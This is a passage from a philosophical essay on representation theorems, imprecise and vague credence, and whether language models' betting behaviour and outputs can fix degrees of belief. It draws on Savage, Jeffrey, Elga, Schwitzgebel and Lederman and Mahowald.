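Savage's result assumes that every function from states to consequences counts as an act, including those with the same consequence in every state. Ana would therefore have to rank an act that gives her a pleasant week in Rome even if an earthquake has flattened the city. Elliott notes that the assumption is easier to accept for an agent that cares about only a few broad consequences, and that later theorems need weaker assumptions.

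Theorems like Savage's also assume that a consequence has the same utility in every state, as Meacham and Weisberg (2011) point out in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*. Without that assumption, a person's bets do not fix a unique credence. Suppose Ana's credence that the bridge is old is 0.5, but every prize is worth 7/3 as much to her if it is old as if it is not. She then weights prizes in the two cases in the ratio 0.5 × 7 to 0.5 × 3, or 7 to 3, so she makes the same bets as she would if her credence were 0.7 and the prizes were worth the same either way. Savage's theorem gives 0.7 because it allows only utilities that do not vary with the state.

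Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) does without artificial acts. His agent ranks propositions, including propositions about what it does. A proposition's desirability is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each would be if the proposition were true. The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the theorem, which assumes a complete and transitive ranking over propositions that one can always subdivide, and a form of continuity. If two propositions cannot both be true, their disjunction ("A or B") must rank between them. A further axiom makes it possible to test whether two equally desirable propositions are also equally probable, by joining a third proposition to each with "or" and checking whether the results are equally desirable. Under these assumptions, at least one pair of probability and desirability functions fits the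 ranking, and usually more than one does.

Suppose an agent gives a good and a bad outcome a credence of 0.5 each, with desirabilities of 1 and −1. We could instead give the good outcome a credence of 0.75 and a desirability of 2/3, and the bad one a credence of 0.25 and a desirability of −2. Credence times desirability is still 0.5 for the good outcome and −0.5 for the bad, so the average desirability is still zero. We get the new values by multiplying each credence by 1 + d/2, where d is the old desirability, and dividing the desirability by the same factor. The new desirability of every proposition is then d / (1 + d/2), which increases with d, so both assignments rank all propositions the same way.

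The recipe fails if some proposition has a desirability below −2, because the factor, and therefore the credence, would be negative. A smaller adjustment might still work. But if desirabilities have no upper or lower limit, every such adjustment makes some probability negative, so the agent's preferences fit only one set of credences. Otherwise, Jeffrey's agent can be fully rational and have a preference for every pair of propositions, and its preferences will still fit both a credence of 0.5 and a credence of 0.75 in the same proposition.

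### What happens when agents break the axioms

Real agents break these axioms. For example, someone violates completeness if they cannot rank a career in law against one in music, and still cannot when the law career pays slightly more.

As evidence that people violate transitivity, Meacham and Weisberg cite the preference reversals that the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic discovered in the 1970s. Many people choose a likely small win over an unlikely large one, but put a higher price on the unlikely one. Suppose a person prefers the safer bet to the long shot, but values the safer bet at four dollars and the long shot at six. Since she prefers six dollars to four, transitivity requires her to prefer the long shot. A defender of transitivity could reply that asking her for a price changed her preference, in which case the method of elicitation helped create the preference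 it was supposed to measure.

The best-known violations of independence follow a pattern that the economist Maurice Allais found. In a version by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, most people preferred 3,000 for sure to an 80% chance of 4,000, but preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. Each option in the second pair is a one-in-four chance of getting the corresponding option in the first. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, the first choice requires u(3,000) to be greater than 0.8 × u(4,000), and the second requires it to be less.

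Daniel Ellsberg devised a similar problem for the sure-thing principle. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". By that principle, yellow should make no difference to either choice, because both bets in the first pair lose on yellow and both in the second pair win on it. The first preference therefore implies a higher credence in red than in black, and the second implies the reverse, so no single set of credences fits both.

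Meacham and Weisberg conclude that expected utility theory describes people poorly. One of their everyday examples is that many of us would drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. We could reconcile this with the theory by supposing that people take special pleasure in bargains on groceries, but if we can adjust utilities to fit any behaviour, they no longer explain why people behave as they do.

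Elliott's paper on the Zen monk defends the link between choice and belief. He argues that nearly every rival to expected utility theory is that theory with additions, such as an allowance for attitudes to risk, and that a gamble's value still rises with the strength of the belief that it will win. This is a fair defence of the general link but a weaker defence of an exact number. If Ana gives too little weight to likely gains, she may value a gamble at 0.7 when her credence in winning is 0.8. Comparing the gamble with a lottery of known chance would cancel this distortion if she treated known and unknown chances alike, but Ellsberg's subjects treated them differently.

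There is also a practical difficulty, since no one can observe an agent's preference between every possible pair of acts. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) recommends tests for finite sets of choices, including one that Federico Echenique and Kota Saito published in 2015. Suppose an agent divides a budget between tickets that pay a dollar if the bridge is old and tickets that pay a dollar if it is not. On Monday the "old" tickets cost twice as much as the "not old" ones, but the agent buys more "old" tickets. On Tuesday both kinds cost the same, and the agent buys more "not old" tickets. If an extra dollar is never worth more to an agent that already has more, Monday's purchase requires a credence of at least two-thirds that the bridge is old and Tuesday's requires a credence of at most one-half, so no single credence and utility function can explain both purchases.

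Echenique and Saito proved that their condition holds if and only if some such pair explains all the choices. Choices that meet the condition may still fit more than one pair. For example, if the agent had bought more "old" tickets on both days, many credences above two-thirds could fit, each with its own utility function. As of August 2026, Andrews knew of no one who had tested a language model for this condition.

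### Why one choice fixes neither quantity

Suppose an agent that reviews code must decide whether to flag a possible bug. Let p be its credence that the bug is real. Flagging a real bug has utility u, a false alarm has utility −1, and staying silent has utility 0. The agent then flags the bug when p × u is greater than 1 − p. It flags the bug if p = 0.2 and u = 5, since 1 is greater than 0.8, and also if p = 0.6 and u = 1, since 0.6 is greater than 0.4. We can't tell from the flag alone whether the agent thinks a bug is unlikely but cares a great deal about catching one, or thinks a bug is likely and cares much less.

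Raising the penalty for a false alarm helps only a little. The agent stops flagging when the penalty, k, reaches p × u / (1 − p). This is 1.25 for the doubtful agent and 1.5 for the confident one, so a penalty of 1.4 would distinguish them. But a doubtful agent with u = 6 would also stop at 1.5. However finely we vary the penalty, we learn only the product of u and the odds, p / (1 − p).

We need choices that depend on only one of the two unknown quantities. To compare credences, we can offer the agent the same prize either if the bug is real or if a fair coin lands heads. As long as the agent wants the prize, and wants it equally either way, its size makes no difference. An agent with a credence of 0.6 bets on the bug, and one with a credence of 0.2 bets on the coin. To compare utilities, we can use a case in which the agent knows that the chance of a real bug is one in three. Flagging then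 has an expected utility of 5/3 − 2/3 = 1 if u = 5, and 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3 if u = 1, so only the agent that cares more flags it. By varying the known chance, we can find the threshold at which each agent starts to flag, 1/(1 + u), which is one in six if u = 5 and one in two if u = 1. Similar offers could show whether the model that refused the bet on the bridge had a low credence or a strong dislike of losing.

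Even an unlimited record of behaviour might not settle exactly how strongly an agent believes and desires things. In *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, Elliott reconstructs an argument for this that Lewis sketched in 1983. Suppose three possible worlds are alike in everything the agent ever does or observes, and differ only in, say, what happens on a distant planet. One interpreter gives them credences of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and values of 3, 6 and 9. Another gives them credences of 0.3, 0.3 and 0, and values of 7, 7 and 5. On both interpretations, the worlds have a total credence of 0.6 and an average value, weighted by credence, of 7. Since nothing the agent observes or does distinguishes the three worlds, both interpreters predict the same behaviour whatever the agent learns. But the first thinks the agent considers the third world the most likely of the three, while the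 second thinks the agent has ruled it out.

Lewis would use charity to choose between them. Elliott argues that Savage's theorem doesn't remove the need for charity, because it starts from a complete ranking of acts and behaviour never supplies one. An agent choosing from a hundred options shows only which one it likes best. To learn how it ranks the 83rd and 84th, we would have to ask what it would choose if it had only those two. But it would first have to learn that the other 98 were gone, which might change many of its other beliefs. Its choice would then reveal the preferences of an agent with different beliefs. Experimenters can offer a language model almost any pair of options in a prompt, but the prompt also gives the model evidence about its situation, so a milder form of the problem remains.

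### Is the representation the agent's real state?

Meacham and Weisberg argue that even when an agent's preferences satisfy every axiom and fit only one probability function, that function may not describe what the agent believes. They note that we could represent a cash machine as a bank teller who never tires, although it isn't one. In another example, a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes all the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He is now confident that a certain plan would endanger Irene Adler, and he wants her in danger, but he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. The theorem would assign him his old beliefs and desires, which he no longer has.

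Lyle Zynda objected that preferences don't fix the numbers we assign to beliefs. A representation theorem shows that only one *probability* function fits the agent's preferences if we use expected utility as the decision rule. Other functions also fit if we change the rule to match. Meacham and Weisberg's example replaces each probability p with 1/(1 − p) − 2, which turns 0.5 into 0 and 0.75 into 2. The results aren't probabilities, but they rank propositions in the same order. Zynda concluded that only the features common to all such representations are real. On this view, a model could really consider one proposition more likely than another, but a figure such as "80%" would be a product of our notation.

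Meacham and Weisberg think Zynda gives up too much. People would immediately choose to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 rather than on George W. Bush being an alien, but they might hesitate between betting that Bush is an alien and betting that Dick Cheney is. The size of the difference in confidence seems to explain this, and order alone cannot. Elliott uses Ramsey's method to justify the sizes of such differences. The value of the gamble on the bridge lies seven-tenths of the way from the worst outcome to the best, and ratios of utility differences do not depend on the choice of zero or unit. This is a good answer if we have independent reason to measure utility by expected value, but Zynda could still change the utility scale and the decision rule together.

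An interpretationist can say that the Holmes example assumes what it needs to prove. Patrick Maher, whose view Elliott discusses, holds that credences and utilities are correct if they make better sense of a person's preferences than any rivals, and that it is enough if the person maximises expected utility relative to them. If nothing Holmes prefers or would prefer has changed, Maher can deny that the blow gave him Moriarty's mind. Meacham and Weisberg anticipate this reply and answer that it needs evidence, which they think psychology does not provide. Beliefs also interact with perception, memory and emotion. For example, someone who knows that cockroaches are harmless may still leave the room rather than brush one off the desk.

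The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* suggests a more modest reply. It accepts that the represented beliefs might not be the agent's own, but treats them as the best explanation of why its preferences fit the pattern. This argument gets stronger as the pattern covers more varied choices, but it is weak for an agent that often breaks the axioms.

Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek's counterexample is a Zen monk who has beliefs but is indifferent between all outcomes. He looks at a mountain and is confident that it is Everest and not K2, but no bet could reveal his credences, because he doesn't care whether he wins. Two such monks could have different credences despite having identical preferences. A chatbot offered a ten-dollar bet may be just as indifferent to winning.

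Elliott replies that we should ask what the monks would prefer if their beliefs stayed the same and their desires changed. If each monk wanted some prize, the one with the higher credence in Everest would pay more for a bet on Everest. He imagines a transparent robot with one compartment for beliefs and another for desires. Observers keep the belief compartment in one state and work out what the robot would prefer for every state of the desire compartment. Two belief states that lead to the same choices now would lead to different choices under some other desires. The method also separates the two interpretations of the three worlds. Each interpreter's own credences and values gave an average of 7, but the first interpreter's credences with the second's values give 6, and the second's credences with the first's values give 4.5. Elliott admits that the method can't detect a swap of both the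 credences and the values of two worlds.

The reply refutes the claim that credences need actual preferences. But it depends on the system having separate states that play the roles of belief and desire. Elliott stipulates that the robot has such states and expects this to be only roughly true of people. Ascribing an exact credence to a system on these grounds relies on facts about its internal workings as well as its choices.

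### Mentalist and behaviourist readings

These disputes depend partly on what decision theory is about. On a behaviourist reading, preferences are dispositions to choose, and credences and utilities compactly describe those dispositions. Elliott associates this notion of preference with Savage and the economist Paul Samuelson. On a mentalist reading, credences and utilities are real states of mind that cause choices, and a preference is itself a mental attitude. Ramsey called the degree of a belief "a causal property of it" and offered choice as a way to measure that property under suitable conditions, though many people remember him for defining belief by betting.

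The behaviourist reading makes credences easy to test, but it limits what they can explain. If "Ana's credence is 0.7" only summarises her bets, it cannot also be the reason she made them. Meacham and Weisberg add that decision theory would lose its use as advice, because anyone with credences and utilities in this sense would maximise expected utility by definition and could never be criticised for failing to. The mentalist can still criticise Holmes for acting against his own beliefs and desires. *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* similarly reverses the usual order, taking probabilities and utilities as given and working out which preferences they justify. Such a theory still needs a separate account of where an agent's probabilities and utilities come from.

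Suppose no choice a language model could make would settle whether its credence was 0.65 or 0.8. A behaviourist would say that neither number is the model's credence, because no further fact could decide between them. A mentalist can hold that one of them is, if a state inside the model plays the role of a belief of that strength. Lewis's view falls in between, because he would first try to choose between the numbers using the principle of charity.

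## What should an interpreter say when behaviour fixes no exact number?

Suppose a ticket pays Ana one dollar if the bridge opened before 1900 and nothing otherwise. She will pay at most 55 cents for the ticket, but if she already has one, she won't sell it for less than 70. Assume that each cent matters equally to her and that she doesn't care about the bridge for its own sake. If she simply traded on an exact credence, her highest buying price and her lowest selling price would be the same. Instead, at any price between 55 and 70 cents, she neither buys nor sells.

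People often behave like this, and we wouldn't normally conclude that Ana has no degree of confidence about the bridge, since she would happily buy the ticket for 10 cents or sell it for 95. A mountain has no exact edge, but it still has a location and a rough size. So behaviour that fixes no exact number does not by itself show that someone has no graded attitude. It is harder to say what we should ascribe, in place of a number, to Ana or to a language model that named the same two prices.

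### Explaining the two prices

Ana's credence might be a range from 0.55 to 0.70. She would then buy only at a price that is good on every probability in the range, and sell only on the same condition. Or her credence might be exactly 0.62, with trading itself costing her something in effort or worry, worth 7 cents when she buys and 8 when she sells. Or her credence might be 0.62 and she might tend to stick with whatever she has, whether that is the ticket or the money. All three explanations fit her prices, but they predict different responses to new offers:

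| New offer | Range of 0.55 to 0.70 | Exactly 0.62, with a fixed cost of trading | Exactly 0.62, with resistance to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ticket pays $100 | Buys up to $55, sells from $70 | Buys up to $61.93, sells from $62.08 | Depends on whether her resistance grows with the stakes |
| The ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads | Buys up to 50 cents, sells from 50 cents | Buys up to 43 cents, sells from 58 cents | Still leaves a gap around 50 cents |
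| She owns nothing and picks either the bridge ticket or one with a known chance of winning | No settled choice if the known chance is between 55% and 70% | Switches at 62% | Switches at 62% |
| Her ticket sells for 65 cents unless she objects, which is free | No settled response | Objects | Lets the sale go ahead |

Another pair of choices can distinguish a range from any exact credence, even one that nobody has measured. Ana first chooses between the bridge ticket and a ticket with a known 62% chance of winning. She then chooses between a ticket that pays if the bridge is *not* old and one with a known 38% chance. If she prefers the known chance both times, no exact credence fits, because it would have to be below 0.62 to explain the first choice and above 0.62 to explain the second. A range from 0.55 to 0.70 does fit if she judges each ticket by its lowest chance of winning, which is 0.55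 for the first bridge ticket and 0.30 for the second.

These choices follow the pattern of Ellsberg's urn. *Distinguishing indeterminate belief from "risk-averse" preferences* (2007) argues that a set of probabilities can make such choices rational, provided that the belief itself is indeterminate. But the test isn't decisive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a rival explanation, that people suspect anyone who offers them a bet of having an advantage over them. Someone with exact credences and that suspicion could choose the same way.

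Ana's responses might also vary from day to day. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, treats this as typical of imprecise credence. When the price of a bet falls inside a person's range, she decides on a whim and could easily have decided the other way. For a bet on a fair coin, this happens only when the price is exactly 50 cents.

But an exact credence can also produce unstable behaviour if something adds noise. Suppose that each time Ana sees a price, she acts on 0.62 plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. She would then buy the ticket about 92% of the time at 55 cents, 66% of the time at 60 cents and 5% of the time at 70 cents. A range alone predicts no particular frequencies between its ends. If Ana's purchases follow the noisy pattern, and the centre stays the same with other prizes, an interpreter has good reason to assign her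 the exact number. If the centre moves with her mood or the wording of the offer, it is hard to see what would make 0.62 her credence rather than 0.63. Researchers have fitted noise models of this kind to language models.

### A set of probabilities as the belief itself

The philosopher James Joyce agrees with Levi that a range can be the belief state itself. Formally, the state is a set of probability functions, each of which assigns an exact probability to every proposition that Ana has a view about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee whose members each have exact opinions. Ana favours an act if all the members do, and has no preference if they disagree. When she gets new evidence, every member updates on it. If she finds a photograph that is four times as likely to exist if the bridge is old, each member multiplies its odds by four, and her range moves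 from 0.55–0.70 to about 0.83–0.90.

The set contains more information than the interval. If Ana knows nothing about how a coin is weighted, her interval might run from 0 to 1 for both heads and tails. But in every member of the set, the two probabilities add up to 1 and one head is at least as likely as two heads in a row. An interpreter who recorded only the intervals would miss these connections, which also affect what Ana will do.

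On this view, a range can reflect unspecific evidence as well as limited brainpower. Elga (2010) ultimately rejects the view in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, but he illustrates it with an example. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How confident should you be that the next object will be toothpaste? Defenders of the view would say that a faster brain would not help, because the evidence is too unspecific to support 54% over 18% or 91%.

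Evidence can also differ in amount while pointing the same way. Ana might give heads a credence of 0.5 for a coin that has landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses, and also for a coin she has never seen tossed. Defenders of exact credences reply that the difference shows up when she learns more. If she starts by treating every possible bias as equally likely, one more head moves her credence from 0.5 to about 0.505 for the tested coin, but from 0.5 to 0.67 for the untested one. This explains the difference in evidence well, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it doesn't justify many people's preference for betting on the tested coin.

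### Supervaluation

Several probability functions might tie as the best interpretation of Ana. An interpretationist could then say either that the whole set is her belief state or that nothing settles which function describes her. Philosophers often develop the second answer using supervaluation, a method they developed for vague words. "Bald" has no exact boundary, but we could acceptably draw one in many places. A sentence is determinately true if it is true on every acceptable boundary, determinately false if it is false on every one, and indeterminate otherwise.

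Rinard (2013), in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, gives a parallel account of credence in which each probability function in the set is one way of making the person's state precise. On this account, it is determinately true that Ana is more than 50% confident that the bridge is old, determinately false that she is 90% confident, and indeterminate whether she is 62% confident.

Supervaluation oddly implies that Ana determinately has an exact credence, because she has one according to every function in the set, even though no particular number is determinately her credence. The blog post *Indeterminacy of representation and representation of indeterminacy* compares this to the sentence "Mount Everest has sharp boundaries", which would be true in any perfectly precise version of English but is false in the English we speak. The post concludes that every exact probability function misrepresents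 someone whose beliefs are indeterminate, and that the set describes her better. This is persuasive if we want to describe Ana's psychology, but the two approaches mostly agree on which ordinary statements about her confidence we can safely make.

### Vague credences and bare comparisons

If 0.62 is too exact for Ana, the endpoints 0.55 and 0.70 may be too exact as well. Lyon argues that most credences have no sharp endpoints, and often shouldn't have them, because most evidence is vague. If a friend tells you only that a man is tall, no exact interval is the right credence for the claim that he is between 6 feet and 6 feet 1 inch.

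Lyon instead models a credence as a fuzzy set of probabilities, each of which belongs to it to a greater or lesser degree. His own credence in rain is a curve that peaks at 0.8 and tails off on both sides. The curve's height at a number shows how good a candidate that number is, not how likely it is to be his real credence. For Ana, 0.62 might be a better candidate than 0.56, and 0.56 a better one than 0.50, with no cut-off. Lyon admits that the curve is also more exact than the state it models. He treats a single number as a summary of a credence's location and an interval as a summary of its spread, so both can be useful though neither is literally correct.

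There might also be no numbers behind Ana's confidence at all. Suppose she is more confident that the bridge is old than that the town hall is, and more confident about the town hall than about the station. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 fit this ranking, but so do 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. If she can also compare the bridge with lotteries of known chance, fewer probabilities fit. She might think the bridge is more likely to be old than a ticket with a 55% chance is to win, and less likely than one with a 70% chance, but be unable to rank it against anything in between. The gaps in such a ranking can be filled in many ways, and if her preferences are otherwise orderly, a representation theorem gives a probability function for each. Together these functions form a set much like Levi's. Someone who thinks comparisons are basic can therefore agree with Levi about everything Ana will do, while treating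 the numbers as a convenient way to write her comparisons down.

### Mixed cases, and no degrees at all

A number can hide what is interesting about a person's attitude. Suppose Ana tells visitors that the bridge is Victorian, but feels no surprise when a guidebook dates it to 1912. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, would call this an in-between case. Superficialism is the view that whether someone believes something depends entirely on facts near the surface, not on the mechanism underneath. Schwitzgebel's version counts dispositions to act, think and have conscious experiences. On this version, to believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be disposed to say so, refuse to wear them, feel revolted by them, think less of a friend's taste for wearing them, and so on.

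He compares beliefs to personality traits. Some people have most of the dispositions of an extravert and others have few. If someone is lively at work and silent at parties, there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether she is an extravert, but she still has a personality. Similarly, Ana's attitude to the bridge could be real but mixed. Giving her a credence of 0.62 would wrongly suggest that she consistently acts and feels like someone who is 62% sure.

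Schwitzgebel thinks a system with no conscious experience could at best be an in-between believer, because it would lack a large part of the pattern. Interpretationists like Dennett are also superficialists by his definition, but this gap doesn't matter to them because they look only at behaviour and surroundings. Schwitzgebel suggests the word "belief*" for the pattern without the experience, and expects people to forget the asterisk.

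We can also make sense of "Ana is 62% confident" without assuming a graded state. Lennertz (2025), in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, distinguishes three views of credences, as theoretical posits that help explain behaviour, as basic states of mind, and as thoughts about probability. On the last view, Ana might believe that her evidence makes it 62% likely that the bridge is old. The number would then be part of what she believes, and her believing it could be all-or-nothing.

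A standard objection concerns Amy, who knows that her package has arrived if and only if a mathematical claim is true. Her evidence settles whether it has arrived, so she knows that the probability on her evidence is either 0 or 1. But she can't do the mathematics, so she may reasonably be about half confident. Lennertz replies that Amy can *accept* a probability of one-half as a guide to action without believing it. His reply allows for states like Dennett's opinions, and a language model that writes "about 80% likely" might have such a state without any graded belief.

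A gap between Ana's buying and selling prices isn't enough for an interpreter to conclude that she has no graded attitude. Suppose she had only learned a rule never to pay more than 55 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar, or sell one for less than 70. She would then quote the same prices for a ticket on a coin toss as for one on the moon being made of cheese, and a photograph of the opening ceremony wouldn't change them, so an interpreter could learn nothing about her confidence from them. But if her prices rise with the evidence and differ sensibly from one claim to another, some graded state explains them better than the rule does, even if no exact number describes it.

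### Desires without exact strengths

As with beliefs, we can represent imprecise desires by a set of functions, here utility functions. If Ana can't choose between a career in law and one in music, one function might give law a utility of 10 and music 6, while another gives law 5 and music 9. She prefers one option to another only if every function in the set gives it a higher utility, so her preferences are incomplete. Weirich, in *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities*, traces this kind of imprecision to a lack of experience that reflection cannot make up for. If Ana has never practised law, more thinking may not tell her how much she would like it.

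The small-improvement test can distinguish this from indifference. If Ana were indifferent, with both careers at 7, adding a signing bonus worth one unit of utility to the law career would make her prefer law, 8 to 7. But with the same bonus, one function in her actual set gives law 11 and music 6, while the other gives law 6 and music 9, so she is still undecided. The bonus would have to be worth more than 4 units for both functions to rank law higher, and an improvement to music would also have to be worth more than 4 for both to rank music higher. The size of the improvement needed on each side measures how incomplete her preference is, much as the gap between her two prices measures the width of her credence.

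If Ana's choices are noisy, we have to compare how often she picks each option. Suppose she picks law over music half the time, and law with the bonus over law without it 99% of the time. If she had exact utilities and the same noise in every choice, law and music would have equal utilities, so she should also pick law with the bonus over music 99% of the time. If she picks it only 52% of the time, she can't have both exact utilities and the same noise in every choice. A defender of exact utilities could reply that very different options are harder to compare, which makes choices between them noisier. We could test this reply by seeing whether her choices become more consistent when she has more time and information.

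Forcing people to choose can make incomplete preferences look like mistakes. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) discusses people who compare pairs of language model answers to provide training data. They usually have to pick one answer, even if they find the two incomparable. If they see the same pair again, they may pick the other answer, and a machine that learns from their choices will then model them as partly irrational. An interpreter who offers a language model only two options could make the same mistake about the model.

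### Elga's bets

Elga argues that a perfectly rational agent never has an imprecise credence. Suppose you know you will be offered two bets on rain, one right after the other. In the first, you lose $10 if it rains and win $15 if it doesn't. In the second, you win $15 if it rains and lose $10 if it doesn't. If you take both, you gain $5 whatever happens, so it would be foolish to refuse both. But if your credence in rain runs from 10% to 80%, each bet looks good on some probabilities in that range and bad on others, so it seems permissible to refuse each one.

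Ana's prices cause the same problem. If someone offers her a bridge ticket for 60 cents and then offers her 65 cents to supply a ticket of the same kind, she can make 5 cents by accepting both offers, whatever the age of the bridge. But she refuses both, because 60 cents is more than she will pay and 65 cents is less than she will accept. Someone with an exact credence would accept at least one, because every number is either above 0.60 or below 0.65.

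Elga considers several rules that might prevent this and rejects them all. Ana could act on the midpoint of her range, 0.625, but then her evidence would determine an exact price even though it is too unspecific to determine an exact credence. Under another rule, refusing the first offer could narrow her range so that she accepts the second, but by the same rule, putting on a raincoat could make someone more confident of rain. She could also plan to accept the second offer if she refuses the first. Elga replies that once the first offer has gone, the second has the same consequences as it would have had alone, and Ana cares only about those consequences.

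Several philosophers, including Chandler in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, have defended imprecise credences against this argument. In one popular reply, Ana always picks the option with the best worst case, and knows that she will. If she buys the first ticket, she will accept the 65 cents, because a sure gain of 5 cents is better than risking an expected loss of 5 cents. If she doesn't buy, she will refuse the 65 cents. She is therefore choosing between a sure gain of 5 cents and nothing, so she buys. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elga has acknowledged that a rule of this kind avoids his problem.

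Mahtani objects that the reply requires Ana to predict her own choices, even though her choices inside the range were unstable, which is what suggested that her credence was imprecise. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks a strict rule governs real people's behaviour. Mahtani suggests that a successful reply must explain why someone whose bets are normally unstable becomes consistent when she sees the two bets as a pair.

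Supervaluation does this. In *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities*, Rinard proposes that an act is determinately permissible if it is permissible on every function in the set, determinately impermissible if it is impermissible on every function, and otherwise neither. It is then indeterminate whether Ana may refuse to buy at 60 cents, and also whether she may refuse to sell at 65. But refusing both is impermissible on every function, so it is determinately impermissible. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, also argues that treating imprecise credence as a kind of vagueness avoids Elga's conclusion. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, think that Elga assumed too much about rationality.

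Even if Elga is right about perfectly rational agents, Ana could still have an imprecise credence and be a little irrational. Interpretationists should take his argument more seriously than others do, because they look for the most rational interpretation, and an exact credence would make some behaviour look more rational. No exact credence explains Ana's refusals by itself, but adding a cost of trading would explain them. If she loses 7 cents in trading costs when she buys and 8 cents when she sells, she is right to turn down a profit of 5 cents.

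### When evidence widens a range

Imprecise credences also have a puzzling effect on learning, called dilation. Suppose Ana's credence that the town's tower is taller than its spire runs from 0.3 to 0.7. A friend who knows the answer covers the markings on a fair coin, writes the true claim on the heads side and the false one on the tails side, and tosses it. Before Ana looks, her credence that it landed heads is 0.5. She then sees "The tower is taller" facing up. The coin landed heads if and only if that claim is true, so her credence in heads now runs from 0.3 to 0.7. Seeing "The spire is taller" would have had the same effect.

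So Ana knows in advance that looking will make her less certain about the coin, whatever she sees. The philosopher Roger White argued that this violates the plausible principle that your credence now should match what you expect it to be later. By this principle, if you know that your credence in heads will be a wide range, you should have that range already.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a good reply on behalf of imprecise credences. Each member of Ana's committee satisfies the principle. A member that gives the tower a probability of 0.7 has a credence in heads of 0.7 after one result and 0.3 after the other, which average to 0.5. The two results also leave Ana in different states, although her range for heads is the same in both. In one state, heads means that the tower is taller, and in the other it means that the spire is taller.

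This reply answers the charge of inconsistency, but the effect on her choices is still strange. If Ana is cautious, she would pay up to 50 cents for a dollar ticket on heads before looking but only 30 cents afterwards, so she might pay not to look. With an exact credence of 0.5 about the tower, her price would stay at 50 cents. An interpreter can therefore also test for a range by checking whether her price changes after she looks.

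### How wide can a range be?

Dennett could tolerate rival interpretations of Ella because both predicted her behaviour well. An imprecise credence must do the same. Suppose we offer Ana the ticket at prices spread evenly from nothing to a dollar. If her range is 0.55 to 0.70, we can predict what she will do in 85% of cases. If it is 0.05 to 0.95, we can do so in only 10%, and if it is 0 to 1, in none. The widest range also produces what philosophers call belief inertia. Evidence multiplies the odds, but a range of odds from zero to infinity stays the same when multiplied by four. An agent with that range would learn nothing from the photograph, so if Ana's prices change when she sees it, her range must have been narrower.

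Even a wide range can support predictions about how bets relate to each other. For example, someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias should still pay no more for a bet on two heads in a row than for a bet on a single head. An interpreter could accept much indeterminacy about single claims if connections like this held reliably.

The bigger danger is adjusting the range after the event. The model that gave 80%, then 65%, then refused an even bet might have a credence that runs from 0.45 to 0.80. If it says 90% tomorrow, we could extend the range to 0.90, and if it then accepts a bet against the bridge at terrible odds, we could extend the range downwards. We would never be wrong, because we would change the range to fit whatever the model did, but the range wouldn't help us predict what it will do next. We could likewise explain why Dennett's lectern stays put by saying that it wants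 to, which predicts nothing we couldn't already predict.

As with the lectern, we should test the range on choices we didn't use to set it. If the model wants the prize, a range of 0.45 to 0.80 implies it will prefer the bridge ticket to a 40% chance of the same prize, and an 85% chance to the bridge ticket, however we word the offers. If these predictions hold, an interpretationist can say that the model has a coarse but real degree of belief. If its preference between the bridge ticket and the 40% chance reverses whenever the wording changes, we shouldn't ascribe even a comparative judgement to it. The model might still count as an in-between believer that the bridge is old, but it would have no degree of confidence for a range to describe.

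## Do language models behave like believers, and which entity would the believer be?

An interpreter who tests whether a model keeps the same preference between two tickets has to decide which choices belong to the same agent. If the model chooses the bridge ticket in one conversation and the lottery ticket in another, one agent may have reversed its preference, or two agents may disagree. We also need some reason to think that any entity behind the text has beliefs before we ask which entity has them.

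### The case for ascribing beliefs

Some sceptics compare language models to photocopiers and printing presses, which transmit what people write without meaning anything themselves. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call this view bibliotechnism and think it explains most of what models write. A sentence like "Shakespeare was born in 1564" can inherit its meaning from the human writing the model learned from, even if nobody had written that exact sentence.

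New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name for them, and give true facts about them. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who criticised the French monarchy in a famous pamphlet, was active during the Reign of Terror, and died in the reaction that followed. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but probably nobody had ever used it for him, so its reference could not have come from the training text.

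Lederman and Mahowald argue that the name "Marion Starlight" doesn't depend on the user's intentions for its reference, even if the user wanted it to stand for whoever the model was describing. The name would still refer to Robespierre if a random process had generated the prompt. Interpretationism explains this more simply by saying that the model intends the name to refer to Robespierre, which also predicts how the model will answer further questions about Marion Starlight. They conclude that anyone who finds interpretationism somewhat plausible should become more confident that models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

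In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that a model's words have no literal meaning, because literal meaning requires certain intentions that a model cannot plausibly have. But a reader can check what GPT-4 wrote about Marion Starlight against Robespierre's life, which is hard to explain if the words mean nothing. A sceptic could reply that the reader supplies the meaning. Lederman and Mahowald also have a reservation about inferring meaning from such checks, since a reader would understand the same words equally well if the wind had traced them in sand.

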